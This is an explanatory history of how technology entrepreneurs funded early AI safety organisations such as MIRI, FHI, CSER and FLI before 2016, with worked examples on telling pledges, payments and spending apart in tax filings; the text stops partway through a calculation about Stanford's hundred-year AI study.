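# Early AI safety funding and lobbying by technology leaders before 2016, and how large the sums were

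## The donors, the recipients and how a gift is counted

AI safety is work explicitly aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Organised work of this kind began around 2000. Until the end of 2015, a few technology entrepreneurs paid for much of it: Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk, and Dustin Moskovitz with his wife Cari Tuna. Some of them also tried to persuade researchers, officials and the public to take the risks seriously.

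How much technology leaders gave depends a good deal on what one counts. In 2015 they announced more than $1 billion for AI that would benefit humanity, nearly all of it in a single December pledge to a new laboratory, OpenAI. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the website of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI trends, estimates that about $3.3 million was spent on AI safety that year. The figures differ because the OpenAI pledge had no payment dates and was made to a laboratory that meant to build AI, while the estimate covers only what people working explicitly on the risks spent that year.

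### The people who gave

Thiel co-founded the online payments company PayPal and became a venture capitalist. He gave through the Thiel Foundation, a private foundation that he funds. *Transparency and Financials*, the disclosure page of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the foundation among donors of $500,000 or more. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* gives 2015 as probably the last year in which he donated in this field.

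Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and then helped to build Skype, which made him rich. Fortune (2020) judged that he had arguably done more about the threat from AI than any other technology investor, though he was far less well known than Musk. He also invested in the AI company DeepMind and served as a director, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Musk, like Thiel, made early money from PayPal, and by 2015 he was running the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX.

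Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. He and Tuna set up a foundation, Good Ventures, whose partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell grew into the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, so the couple's AI grants usually carry Open Philanthropy's name. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

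### The organisations that received

The oldest recipient is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to its tax return, its purpose at first was to build a safe AI itself: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

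Two university centres followed in Britain. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, dates from 2005. According to his CERN biography, Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit founded in 2014. The physicist Max Tegmark is its president, and Tallinn is one of its co-founders. In 2015 it relied almost entirely on volunteers. OpenAI was founded last, as a nonprofit research laboratory with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs.

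The donors and recipients overlap. Tallinn helped to create two of the organisations on this list, and Musk co-chaired a third while funding it. An organisation that reports a donor's gifts is therefore sometimes reporting on one of its own founders, which is a reason to check a tax return or a set of accounts as well.

Most of the dates below come from Timelines Wiki, including its *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The dates of Thiel's two matching gifts come from a profile at Live Forever Club, a weak source. A matching gift is a donor's promise to add a set amount for each dollar that others give, up to a ceiling, so the donor may pay less than the ceiling.

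| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2000 | The founders set up the Singularity Institute |
| 8 April 2001 | The Singularity Institute, now tax-exempt, starts to accept donations |
| 2005 | FHI opens at Oxford |
| February 2006 | Thiel offers the Singularity Institute $100,000 in matching funds |
| May 2007 | Thiel provides half of a $400,000 matching fund |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind |
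| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI; CSER launches in July |
| 26 January 2014 | Google announces that it has bought DeepMind |
| March to May 2014 | Tegmark, Tallinn and others found FLI |
| January 2015 | FLI holds a conference on AI in Puerto Rico; Musk announces $10 million for research |
| 1 July 2015 | FLI names the winners of its first research grants |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy adds $1.2 million to FLI's grant programme |
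| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI announces its launch and a $1 billion pledge |

### How one gift becomes four figures

A pledge is a promise of money, which the donor may pay late, in part or never. A payment is money that reached the recipient. Tax filings, accounts, grant records or sworn testimony can establish it. Spending is what an organisation used for its work in a given year. It can come a year or more after the payment, because universities take months to process a grant and hire people. Regranting means passing a donor's money on through an intermediary.

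Suppose a donor promises a nonprofit $10 million in year 1. She pays $4 million at once and $3 million in each of the next two years. The nonprofit does no research of its own and sends each instalment straight to a university, where researchers spend it a year later.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor promises | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Donor pays the nonprofit | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
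| Nonprofit pays the university | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| University spends | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A donor might announce a $10 million gift to AI safety and pay $4 million of it in year 1 to a nonprofit, which passes the money to a university that spends none of it on research that year. The press release would show $10 million and the donor's bank statements $4 million, while research spending from the gift would be zero. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Adding up the income of every organisation in the field would give $8 million, which is wrong because it counts the same $4 million twice.

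The nonprofit's bookkeeping can produce yet another number. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, deals with a pledge payable over three years in its guidance on *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. A nonprofit on the cash method reports only what it receives each year, here $4 million in year 1. A nonprofit on the accrual method, which books income when it becomes due rather than when it arrives, may discount the whole pledge to its present value and report that in the first year. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, and the later payments one and two years away, the invented pledge comes to

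4 + 3/1.05 + 3/1.05² ≈ $9.6 million

in year 1, and the remaining $0.4 million or so enters the books over the next two years. Someone comparing the returns for years 1 and 2 might think that the donor had lost interest, although she was paying exactly on schedule.

Journalists confused pledges with donations and spending as soon as there was a large pledge to report. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its launch announcement that the funders "have committed $1 billion" and that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. On the same day, Fortune (2015) referred to "the $1 billion donated". Two days later, SiliconANGLE (2015) reported the same pledge under the headline *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm*.

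Musk's gift to FLI has a similar spread of figures. Musk announced $10 million. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), FLI awarded $7.1 million in grants during the year, with some help from Open Philanthropy, and counted $2.9 million as spent, mostly on first instalments to research teams. The AI Impacts estimate counts money when the work is done, and assumes that the grant winners spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. The 2015 figure for this grant programme could therefore be $10 million, $7.1 million, $2.9 million or zero, depending on whether it counts money announced, awarded, spent by FLI or spent by the grant winners.

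### What the records can show

Form 990 is the annual return that most US nonprofits must file with the IRS and make public. It lists the organisation's revenue, expenses, assets and pay for senior people. Nonprofits with revenue under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 may file a shorter form, and those with revenue under $50,000 need only submit an electronic postcard. The newsroom ProPublica republishes the figures, but its digitised data begin with returns that the IRS processed in 2012, so figures for the Singularity Institute's first decade must come from older scans. The OpenAI figures in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* start with 2016, the year after the pledge.

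Nonprofits report donors' names on a separate attachment, Schedule B. Under the general rule in the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a nonprofit lists everyone who gave $5,000 or more in the year. Charities with broad public support may list only those who gave at least $5,000 and more than 2 per cent of total contributions. In the IRS's example, a charity that received $700,000 can leave out a donor who gave $11,000, because 2 per cent of the total is $14,000. Even when donors are listed, a charity may withhold their names and addresses from the public, though it must disclose the amounts unless they would clearly identify the donor. Private foundations, however, must disclose the whole schedule. They must also list the grants they pay, which makes the Thiel Foundation's giving easier to trace than an individual's.

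A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, called the sponsor. The donor puts money into the account and recommends grants from it. According to the IRS, the sponsor has legal control of the money as soon as it is contributed, and the donor can only advise on its use. The recipient records the gift as coming from the fund. Money that has left the donor may not yet have reached a working charity. In an example from IRS testimony, a donor contributes $1,000,000, deducts all of it that year, and advises on where it should go in later years.

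FLI's grants ran through such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which may explain why its spending figures for 2015 differ. Its annual report lists $2.9 million of spending, while its Form 990 lists $1,704,686 of expenses and $2,107,287 of revenue, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Any grants that the community foundation paid directly to universities would belong on the community foundation's return, not FLI's. FLI's return also doesn't name Musk.

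An organisation's own donor list can supply missing names, but not the years of the gifts. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 for Tallinn. These are lifetime totals from a list that MIRI last updated in April 2026, so neither shows how much was given before 2016. Tallinn's total also includes "matching funds leveraged", money that others gave because he did. The list covers only donors of $5,000 or more who agreed to appear, and MIRI's disclosure page includes three anonymous cryptocurrency investors among MIRI's largest supporters.

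The same list includes an example of regranting. MIRI credits FLI with giving $412,252. FLI's 2015 awards included $250,000 for a MIRI research project and $49,310 for AI Impacts, which MIRI housed at the time, and the money for those awards came largely from Musk. Adding Musk's gift to FLI and FLI's gifts to MIRI together would therefore count some of the money twice. The AI Impacts estimate tries to remove such overlaps but acknowledges that it may have missed some.

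British records are harder to use. FHI and CSER were parts of universities and did not publish their own statutory accounts. Oxford and Cambridge report research income and donations as totals for the whole university, so a gift of a few hundred thousand pounds cannot be identified. Their financial year ends on 31 July, so each set of accounts covers parts of two calendar years and does not match the periods in the American returns. Separate UK charities also file accounts, but generally without a public list of donors. Grant announcements and the centres' own reports are usually better evidence for gifts to FHI and CSER.

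Court testimony can supply details that all these documents leave out, because a witness under oath may have to say who paid, how much and when. But it exists only where somebody sued, and lawyers ask about the payments that matter to their case. Testimony from memory about events ten years earlier also needs checking against bank records, if the parties produced any.

Lobbying registers cover influence rather than gifts. In US law, lobbying means trying to influence specific legislation or certain officials, and people must report it above set thresholds. Advocacy is broader and includes speeches, open letters, conferences and private conversations meant to change minds, most of which nobody has to register. Some registers also contain financial accounts. The Future of Life Institute's entry in the German parliament's register includes its *2023 financial statement*, which reports donor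 contributions of $4,874,714 as a single line. A conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico that one donor paid for entirely would ordinarily not appear in a register of this kind.

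## Gifts to the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, 2000 to 2015

The Singularity Institute was the one obvious place for the first technology entrepreneurs who wanted to fund AI safety to send their money. It was five years older than FHI, and it took gifts from Thiel, Tallinn and many smaller donors both before and after it became MIRI in 2013. Its tax returns give a fairly complete account of its income from 2010 on, but they are a poor record of who gave the money.

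### An institute that set out to build AI

Brian and Sabine Atkins, who co-founded the institute with Yudkowsky, also financed it at the start, though the amount is hard to establish. They are not on the November 2021 or April 2026 copy of MIRI's list of top contributors, but donors choose whether to be listed, so their absence does not mean that they gave little.

*SIAI* (2011) is the best guide to the institute's early tax returns. It is an outsider's reading of the 2002 to 2009 filings, posted on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky set up in 2009. From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants rather than a salary. According to the returns, no public funds went into these grants, because he was also an officer. If so, the money probably came from insiders. The Atkinses are the obvious candidates, but the study does not identify who paid.

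At first the money went towards trying to build AI. Between 2001 and 2003 the institute sponsored Flare, a programming language for AI development, and then cancelled it. During those years Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, according to Timelines Wiki. But the institute's official mission still involved building AI. In May 2007 it became "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In 2008 the institute helped to start OpenCog, a project to design such systems under the institute's research director, Ben Goertzel.

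The 2010 version of the institute's stated purpose included developing "the theory and particulars" of safe AI and fostering a research community. In 2013 the institute first made its main purpose "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", but it kept the option of building such an intelligence itself "as necessary".

It seems right to count the early gifts as money for preventing harm, even though they went to an organisation that meant to build AI. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published in 2001, was about how to keep a self-improving system friendly to humanity. In its 2016 explanation of a grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy credited the institute with in-depth public writing on value alignment from 2001. Value alignment means giving an AI goals that match what people want, and Open Philanthropy believed that very few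 others were paying it much attention then.

### Thiel's gifts

Thiel's support began with his $100,000 match for a fundraising drive that ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. Timelines Wiki records the match as successful. Live Forever Club dates it to February 2006, the month the drive closed. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors on 13 February.

The offer was large for an organisation of this size. A completed drive was worth $200,000, half of it from Thiel, while the institute's assets at the start of 2006 were about $165,000. The evidence that he paid is limited, because *SIAI* takes the 2006 figure from a conversation with the institute rather than from a tax return.

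The 2007 match is better documented. Thiel's half of the fund could have cost him up to $200,000, but *SIAI* lists his contribution for that year as $125,000, alongside $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Perhaps Thiel paid the rest in another year, or the drive attracted too few gifts to reach the ceiling. Counting the full pledge as a payment would overstate his 2007 giving by 60 per cent.

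These sums paid for staff. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), the institute said it paid Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year and its president, Michael Vassar, $60,000. At that rate, Thiel's $125,000 would have covered Yudkowsky's salary for about a year and a half.

The older copy of MIRI's list, from November 2021, helps to date the Thiel Foundation's $1,627,000. MIRI sorted donors by whether they had given at least $500 in 2015 or later, and it listed the Thiel Foundation among the past contributors, with the same total as today. So practically all of the $1,627,000 dates from before 2015, unlike most other large totals on the list.

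Subtracting $100,000 for 2006 and $125,000 for 2007 leaves about $1.4 million for the later gifts, nearly all of it between 2008 and 2014. This assumes that the total includes both Thiel's personal gifts and his foundation's, and that MIRI has not credited him with money other people donated in response to his matches. If the total includes $100,000 of other people's money from 2006 and $200,000 from 2007, Thiel's own payments come to about $1.3 million over the whole period. The place to look for a year-by-year split is the foundation's tax returns.

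### The Singularity Summits

Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil also helped the institute found its best-known activity, the Singularity Summit. This annual conference was about the singularity, the idea that machines will overtake human intelligence and transform the world. The institute held the first one at Stanford University in May 2006.

In September 2007 Thiel hosted the launch party for the second Summit at his San Francisco townhouse, with perhaps 100 guests, according to Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He also took part in the 2006 and 2011 Summits. His name and contacts were presumably useful to an institute with a handful of staff, though nobody can put a dollar figure on them. The available figures also don't separate any money he gave for the Summits from his general support.

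The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, nearly as much as Thiel gave the institute that year. In 2008 the institute began charging for registration and taking sponsors, and by 2010 the conference was making a surplus. Programme income, which *SIAI* attributes entirely to the Summit at that time, rose from $158,891 in 2010 to $295,086 in 2012. The conference also brought the institute press coverage and potential donors.

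In December 2012 Singularity University, an organisation with much broader interests in technology, announced that it had acquired the Summit. The institute reported $332,324 from sales of assets in its 2012 return and $365,806 in its 2013 return. These figures may include the price of the Summit, but ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives no breakdown.

### Why Thiel lost interest

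Thiel gave his own explanation in a talk at the Oxford Union, and the blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the passage. He said that when he became involved, people in these circles thought AI somewhat dangerous, but the general mood was utopian and the institute wanted faster progress. By 2015 he felt that it was no longer pushing AI as hard and had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". In his view, it had moved from transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits, to something "Luddite". He saw confirmation in Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, which announced that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should try to die with more dignity.

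His view has hardened since. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he disliked "the luddites" and the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, but that they were winning the arguments about AI (*Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, 2024). Gizmodo later reported a talk in which he described the Antichrist of the 21st century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

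Thiel is right that the institute grew out of enthusiasm for superhuman AI. Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* in January 2000. But the concern with safety also came early. *Creating Friendly AI* came out more than four years before Thiel's first match, and the tax returns of 2005 and 2006 used the word "Friendly" in stating the institute's purpose. Thiel had stopped giving by 2015, possibly because of doubts he had formed by then, but not because of a post from 2022.

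The institute had also dropped much of the activity Thiel had personally taken part in. It sold the Summit, and in April 2013 it announced that it would scale back public outreach and focus on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It presented this as a better use of its resources, not as a retreat from technology. Thiel was still willing to back its people as late as 2012, when he put $500,000 into MetaMed, a medical advice company that Vassar left the institute to start.

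### What Tallinn had given by the end of 2015

Tallinn's total through 2015 is harder to establish because he kept giving. MIRI credited him with $1,085,447 in November 2021 and $546,000 more than that in April 2026. The 2021 figure is therefore the most he could have given by the end of 2015.

It is a loose ceiling, since the total has three parts:

1,085,447 = gifts to the end of 2015 + gifts from 2016 to November 2021 + matching funds leveraged

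Only the total is public, and counting other donors' gifts that Tallinn matched could inflate it. For example, from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, Tallinn and Edwin Evans, another large donor, matched gifts to the institute dollar for dollar up to $125,000. If other donors gave the full $125,000 and the two men split the match equally, Tallinn paid $62,500. If MIRI also credits him with half of what the other donors gave, his total rises by $125,000, twice what he paid.

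If all of Tallinn's gifts had worked this way, the 2021 total would represent about $543,000 of his own money. That is an extreme assumption, and even then some of the money could have arrived after 2015.

The minimum is harder to establish. The 2010 drive is good evidence that Tallinn was giving by then, but Timelines Wiki does not record how he and Evans divided the match or whether other donors gave enough to use all of it. By the end of 2015, Tallinn had therefore given between a share of one $125,000 match and $1.09 million. His actual total is probably well inside that range, but these records are not detailed enough to narrow it. His 2026 total of $1.6 million is too high to use for the early period.

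### McCaleb and the other large donors

Jed McCaleb founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and created Ripple, a payment network with its own cryptocurrency, XRP. Around January 2014 he gave MIRI XRP worth $500,000. His total is $773,137 in both copies of MIRI's list, but he appears in the 2026 copy among those who gave at least $500 in the previous five years. If MIRI applied its own rule, he gave at least $500 of this total between about May and November 2021. He had therefore given between $500,000 and roughly $772,600 by the end of 2015.

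MIRI's return for 2014 shows a loss of $129,329 on sales of assets, which is why its revenue that year was lower than its contributions. A fall in the price of donated XRP before MIRI sold it would explain the loss, though ProPublica does not identify the assets.

As of November 2021, Evans was credited with $564,197 and the donor Loren Merritt with $750,000, though both totals may include gifts from after 2015. The older copy lists Cartmell ($146,700), the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt ($25,000) and the company Quixey ($15,000) as past contributors, so practically all of their giving came before 2015. FLI's total in the older copy was $250,252, including its 2015 grant.

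Both copies omit Zahra, a donor of $123,000 who gave about as much as Thiel in 2007. The list can be used to put an upper limit on what a named person gave, but other large donors may also be missing from it.

Large donors also began to help run the institute. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a contractor had been stealing from it. The institute reported a loss of $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel had paid in 2007, and later recovered some of it. According to a comment under *SIAI*, the board changed substantially afterwards, and three recent major donors took seats alongside Vassar and Yudkowsky. The returns for 2014 and 2015 list Evans as chairman.

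### Income and spending, 2010 to 2015

The figures below, in thousands of dollars, come from the institute's Forms 990. Revenue also includes investment income and gains or losses on assets, so the two income columns do not add up to the revenue figure.

| Year | Revenue | Contributions | Programme income | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 915 | 756 | 159 | 645 | 440 |
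| 2011 | 946 | 664 | 282 | 956 | 430 |
| 2012 | 1,634 | 1,006 | 295 | 1,314 | 752 |
| 2013 | 1,722 | 1,329 | 1 | 702 | 1,778 |
| 2014 | 1,128 | 1,238 | 7 | 948 | 2,186 |
| 2015 | 1,659 | 1,584 | 22 | 1,653 | 2,257 |
| Total | 8,005 | 6,577 | 766 | 6,217 | |

Donors contributed about $6.6 million over six years. The institute spent less than it received and built up a reserve, most of it in 2013, when it no longer had a Summit to run and spent only $702,000. At the end of 2015 its net assets would have covered about 16 months of spending at that year's rate, up from less than a year in 2009.

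Only upper limits are available for the largest donors' shares. The next table compares the most each man could have given by the end of 2015 with total contributions from 2010 to 2015.

| Donor | Ceiling on gifts | Ceiling as share of contributions, 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | 25% |
| Tallinn | $1,085,447 | 17% |
| McCaleb | $773,137 | 12% |
| All three | $3,485,584 | 53% |

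The real share was lower, perhaps much lower, because Thiel gave some of his money before 2010 and Tallinn's figure includes later gifts and other people's matching money. So at least 47 per cent of contributions, about $3.1 million, came from other donors, unless one of the three also gave under another name. The institute did not live off two or three rich men in these years, contrary to the usual picture.

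McCaleb's $500,000 was 40 per cent of all contributions in 2014, or 38 per cent of those in 2013 if the institute booked it a few weeks earlier. In 2007 the three largest known donors gave $323,000 between them, and *SIAI* describes that year's public support as largely their gifts. Its author had expected many small donors but found a "heavy reliance on major donor support".

### Karnofsky's case against funding the institute

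Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made the most prominent outside argument against giving to the institute, after studying it for more than a year. In February 2011 he questioned its staff about their plans, including a proposal, largely unrelated to AI, for expert panels on commonly misunderstood subjects. That May and June he corresponded with Tallinn about the institute's work. Dario Amodei, later a founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined their first telephone call.

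Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He objected that the institute's work was speculative, had little empirical grounding and offered donors no results by which to judge it. He argued that an AI built to pursue a supposedly friendly goal would be extremely dangerous if its designers had made any mistake, so an institute working towards one might add to the risk. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer design, a "tool" that works out an answer and shows it to people, who then decide what to do. Finally, he doubted that it was a capable organisation, because it had few impressive endorsements and little to show for a decade's work.

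That June, Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools. He did not think such a system was clearly safer or simpler, since people would still have to trust plans too complicated for them to check. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, replied for the organisation on 10 July. He conceded it had been run inefficiently, but said it was improving and argued that it was a good place to donate.

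Karnofsky's essay does not seem to have deterred donors. Contributions rose from $664,000 in 2011 to $1 million in 2012 and $1.3 million in 2013. Within a year, the institute dropped the Summit and turned to technical research, which met some of the criticism. But Muehlhauser had been arguing for a narrower focus since before the essay, so it is hard to say how much Karnofsky influenced these changes.

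Four years later, in 2016, Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy and helped to decide on its grant of $500,000 to MIRI, which it made despite "strong reservations". It had asked four technical advisers, including Amodei, and eight outside academics to review MIRI's recent work. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers concluded that the work was roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy therefore rejected a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

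MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. That may be true, but it leaves donors with no practical way to tell good work from bad, which was close to Karnofsky's complaint in 2012.

His opinion of AI safety as a cause had changed more than his opinion of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy now considered risks from advanced AI an outstanding area for giving, and said that several years of informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate them. It wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early, and it thought its judgement of the research might be wrong. In October 2017, after MIRI had published a well-received paper on reasoning under uncertainty, Open Philanthropy granted it another $3.75 million over three years, more than half of what all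 donors combined had given MIRI from 2010 to 2015.

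## Money for university centres at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford

MIRI could spend donations directly on salaries, whereas a university centre usually began with a founding gift that paid for a director and a few researchers on fixed contracts. Their academic posts let them apply for larger grants from public bodies and charitable trusts, so a modest private gift could in principle bring in far more than its value. FHI at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge both tried this, with mixed results. The donor to Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) intended his gift to last a century.

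### James Martin's gift and FHI

In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and author, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history (Ough, 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*). The money set up what is now the Oxford Martin School, for research on the large problems of the century. A small part of it paid for FHI.

Bostrom was already at Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow. He heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. FHI's staff used to say that he won Martin over at a dinner. Bostrom no longer remembers when each dinner took place, and Martin died in 2013.

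The first grant paid for a few people for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives the best figures for later funding. Sandberg was at FHI from January 2006 until it closed in April 2024, and he warns that his history is biased and incomplete.

| Source of FHI's money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
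| Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| One unnamed private donor, supplementing that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| A small number of private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

The £760,000 may or may not include the unnamed donor's £225,000, so the total is either £4.16 million or about £4.39 million. Both totals fit Sandberg's rounded split for 2005 to 2016 of 60 per cent from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors.

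That split leaves out public grants, which FHI had from the start. Its first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg doesn't say how much of that money FHI received, but private donors probably provided less than 20 per cent of FHI's total funding.

### What technology donors added at Oxford

Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, calls Tallinn a prominent donor to FHI but gives no amount. Tallinn's gifts before 2016 must be part of the private donors' total, which was at most £985,000, but his share is unknown.

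£985,000 is about $1.6 million at $1.60 to the pound, a typical rate for the early 2010s. Donors gave MIRI $6.6 million between 2010 and 2015. Over a decade, private donors therefore gave FHI at most a quarter of what MIRI raised in six years. This is a little surprising, since FHI was part of Oxford and MIRI had no university affiliation.

The technology investor Alexander Tamas probably contributed too, since before 2016 FHI had an Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety. Sandberg gives no amount for it and doesn't say whether Tamas donated the £225,000. Musk's money came later, through FLI's 2015 grants, which also paid for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy.

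### How much of FHI's budget was for AI safety

In its first few years, FHI worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, but also on global catastrophes and methods for thinking about uncertain questions. Its members had long discussed the danger from AI, but it became a main research topic only around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risks, those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011. That year it hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher, and in 2012 it hired Daniel Dewey, who later reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy.

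Much of the Martin School's first £1.3 million therefore paid for other things. The second grant was closer to the subject, but it covered long-range technological change in general. The same programme produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that automation might put 47 per cent of jobs at risk, which isn't AI safety in the sense used here. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers might all fail together because they relied on the same catastrophe models.

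Sandberg gives totals rather than yearly budgets. If spread evenly, the second Martin School grant and its private supplement come to £475,000 a year from 2012 to 2014, and Amlin's money adds £225,000 a year from 2013. The combined £700,000 a year, or about $1.1 million, roughly matches the figure in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), which puts FHI's annual budget at about $1 million.

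One later estimate puts FHI's relevant spending at $0.8 million in both 2014 and 2015. That looks slightly high, because it leaves only $200,000 of a $1 million budget for everything else, and Amlin alone was paying about $360,000 a year for research on insurance. But some staff did both kinds of work. The Amlin team in January 2014 included Bostrom and, it seems, Armstrong, so any estimate depends on how much of their time is counted as relevant.

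The grants also shaped the research. In the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong commenter who said FHI had to "chase academic funding pots" because private money was short, and who worried that potential donors would then see the less relevant work as a reason not to give.

Public grants also supported FHI's core interests indirectly. According to Sandberg, staff produced what the European project required while keeping some room for the questions that really interested them. A grant for the ethics of enhancement may therefore have paid for some thinking about extinction, though nobody could now work out how much money went to it.

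### Tallinn's seed money at Cambridge

Price, Tallinn and Rees announced CSER in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. Tallinn contributed his reputation as well as money. By Price's own account, he had heard the arguments about existential risk many times but began to take them seriously because Tallinn, who was known for practical software work, did.

After the announcement, Price approached FHI about raising money together. In January 2013 they applied to the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research, for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were to lead it. The application passed the first two rounds of assessment, and the council was due to decide at the end of the year.

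In the meantime, Tallinn's seed donation kept the centre running. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, which CSER's acting manager posted around August 2013, shows that the donation was paying for lectures, workshops, public outreach, and staff time for grant applications and fundraising. It also bought part of the manager's time from FHI in Oxford, which could use the money to hire part-time help.

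The European Research Council ranked the application highly but turned it down in the final round. CSER then announced two new sponsors: Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies. Their money was to pay for the coming year's events, fundraising and outreach, much the same things Tallinn had been paying for.

Neither CSER nor its acting manager gave the size of any of these gifts. Tallinn's was probably small by the standards of a research centre, because it covered part of a salary and some events. The manager expected to hire a full research team the following spring only if the European money came through. Tallinn's share of the budget after 2013 can't be worked out either, but he was no longer the only donor.

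Listing a famous person as an adviser to a centre is not evidence that they gave it money. Musk was one of CSER's advisers, but when CSER (2015) welcomed his $10 million for AI research that January, FLI was going to run the grants.

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust awarded £10 million for a new centre at Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The trust is a British research charity whose money came from William Lever, a soap manufacturer, rather than from a technology leader. The centre started work in 2016, so the award added nothing to research spending before then.

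The £10 million was more than twice the total in Sandberg's list for FHI's first decade, and at least ten times what FHI's private donors gave before 2016. Tallinn may deserve some indirect credit, since his seed money had paid people at CSER to look for academic and philanthropic grants. But the award doesn't belong in a total of technology leaders' giving, where it would be far larger than their gifts to universities.

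### The Horvitz gift to Stanford

Eric Horvitz, a senior research manager at Microsoft, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The study ended with a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2009. One group considered the near term, another the more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third legal and ethical problems. Horvitz decided that many of the questions were too large for a single study. In *Reflections and Framing* (2014), he says that he took a proposal for a hundred-year programme to Stanford early in 2014 and that the university accepted it in June.

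Horvitz and his wife Mary paid for Stanford's 100-year study of artificial intelligence. Future Timeline's *Scientists to begin 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2014), which appears to repeat Stanford's announcement, describes their gift as a private philanthropic initiative. Neither Horvitz's own memo nor The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015) gives the amount, but Horvitz said that the gift was enough to fund the study for a century and that it might grow.

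That is less informative than it sounds, because the size of the gift depends on what the study costs to run. Suppose the fund earns 4 per cent a year after inflation and has to last 100 years. At the start it needs

(1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰⁰)/0.04 ≈ 24.5

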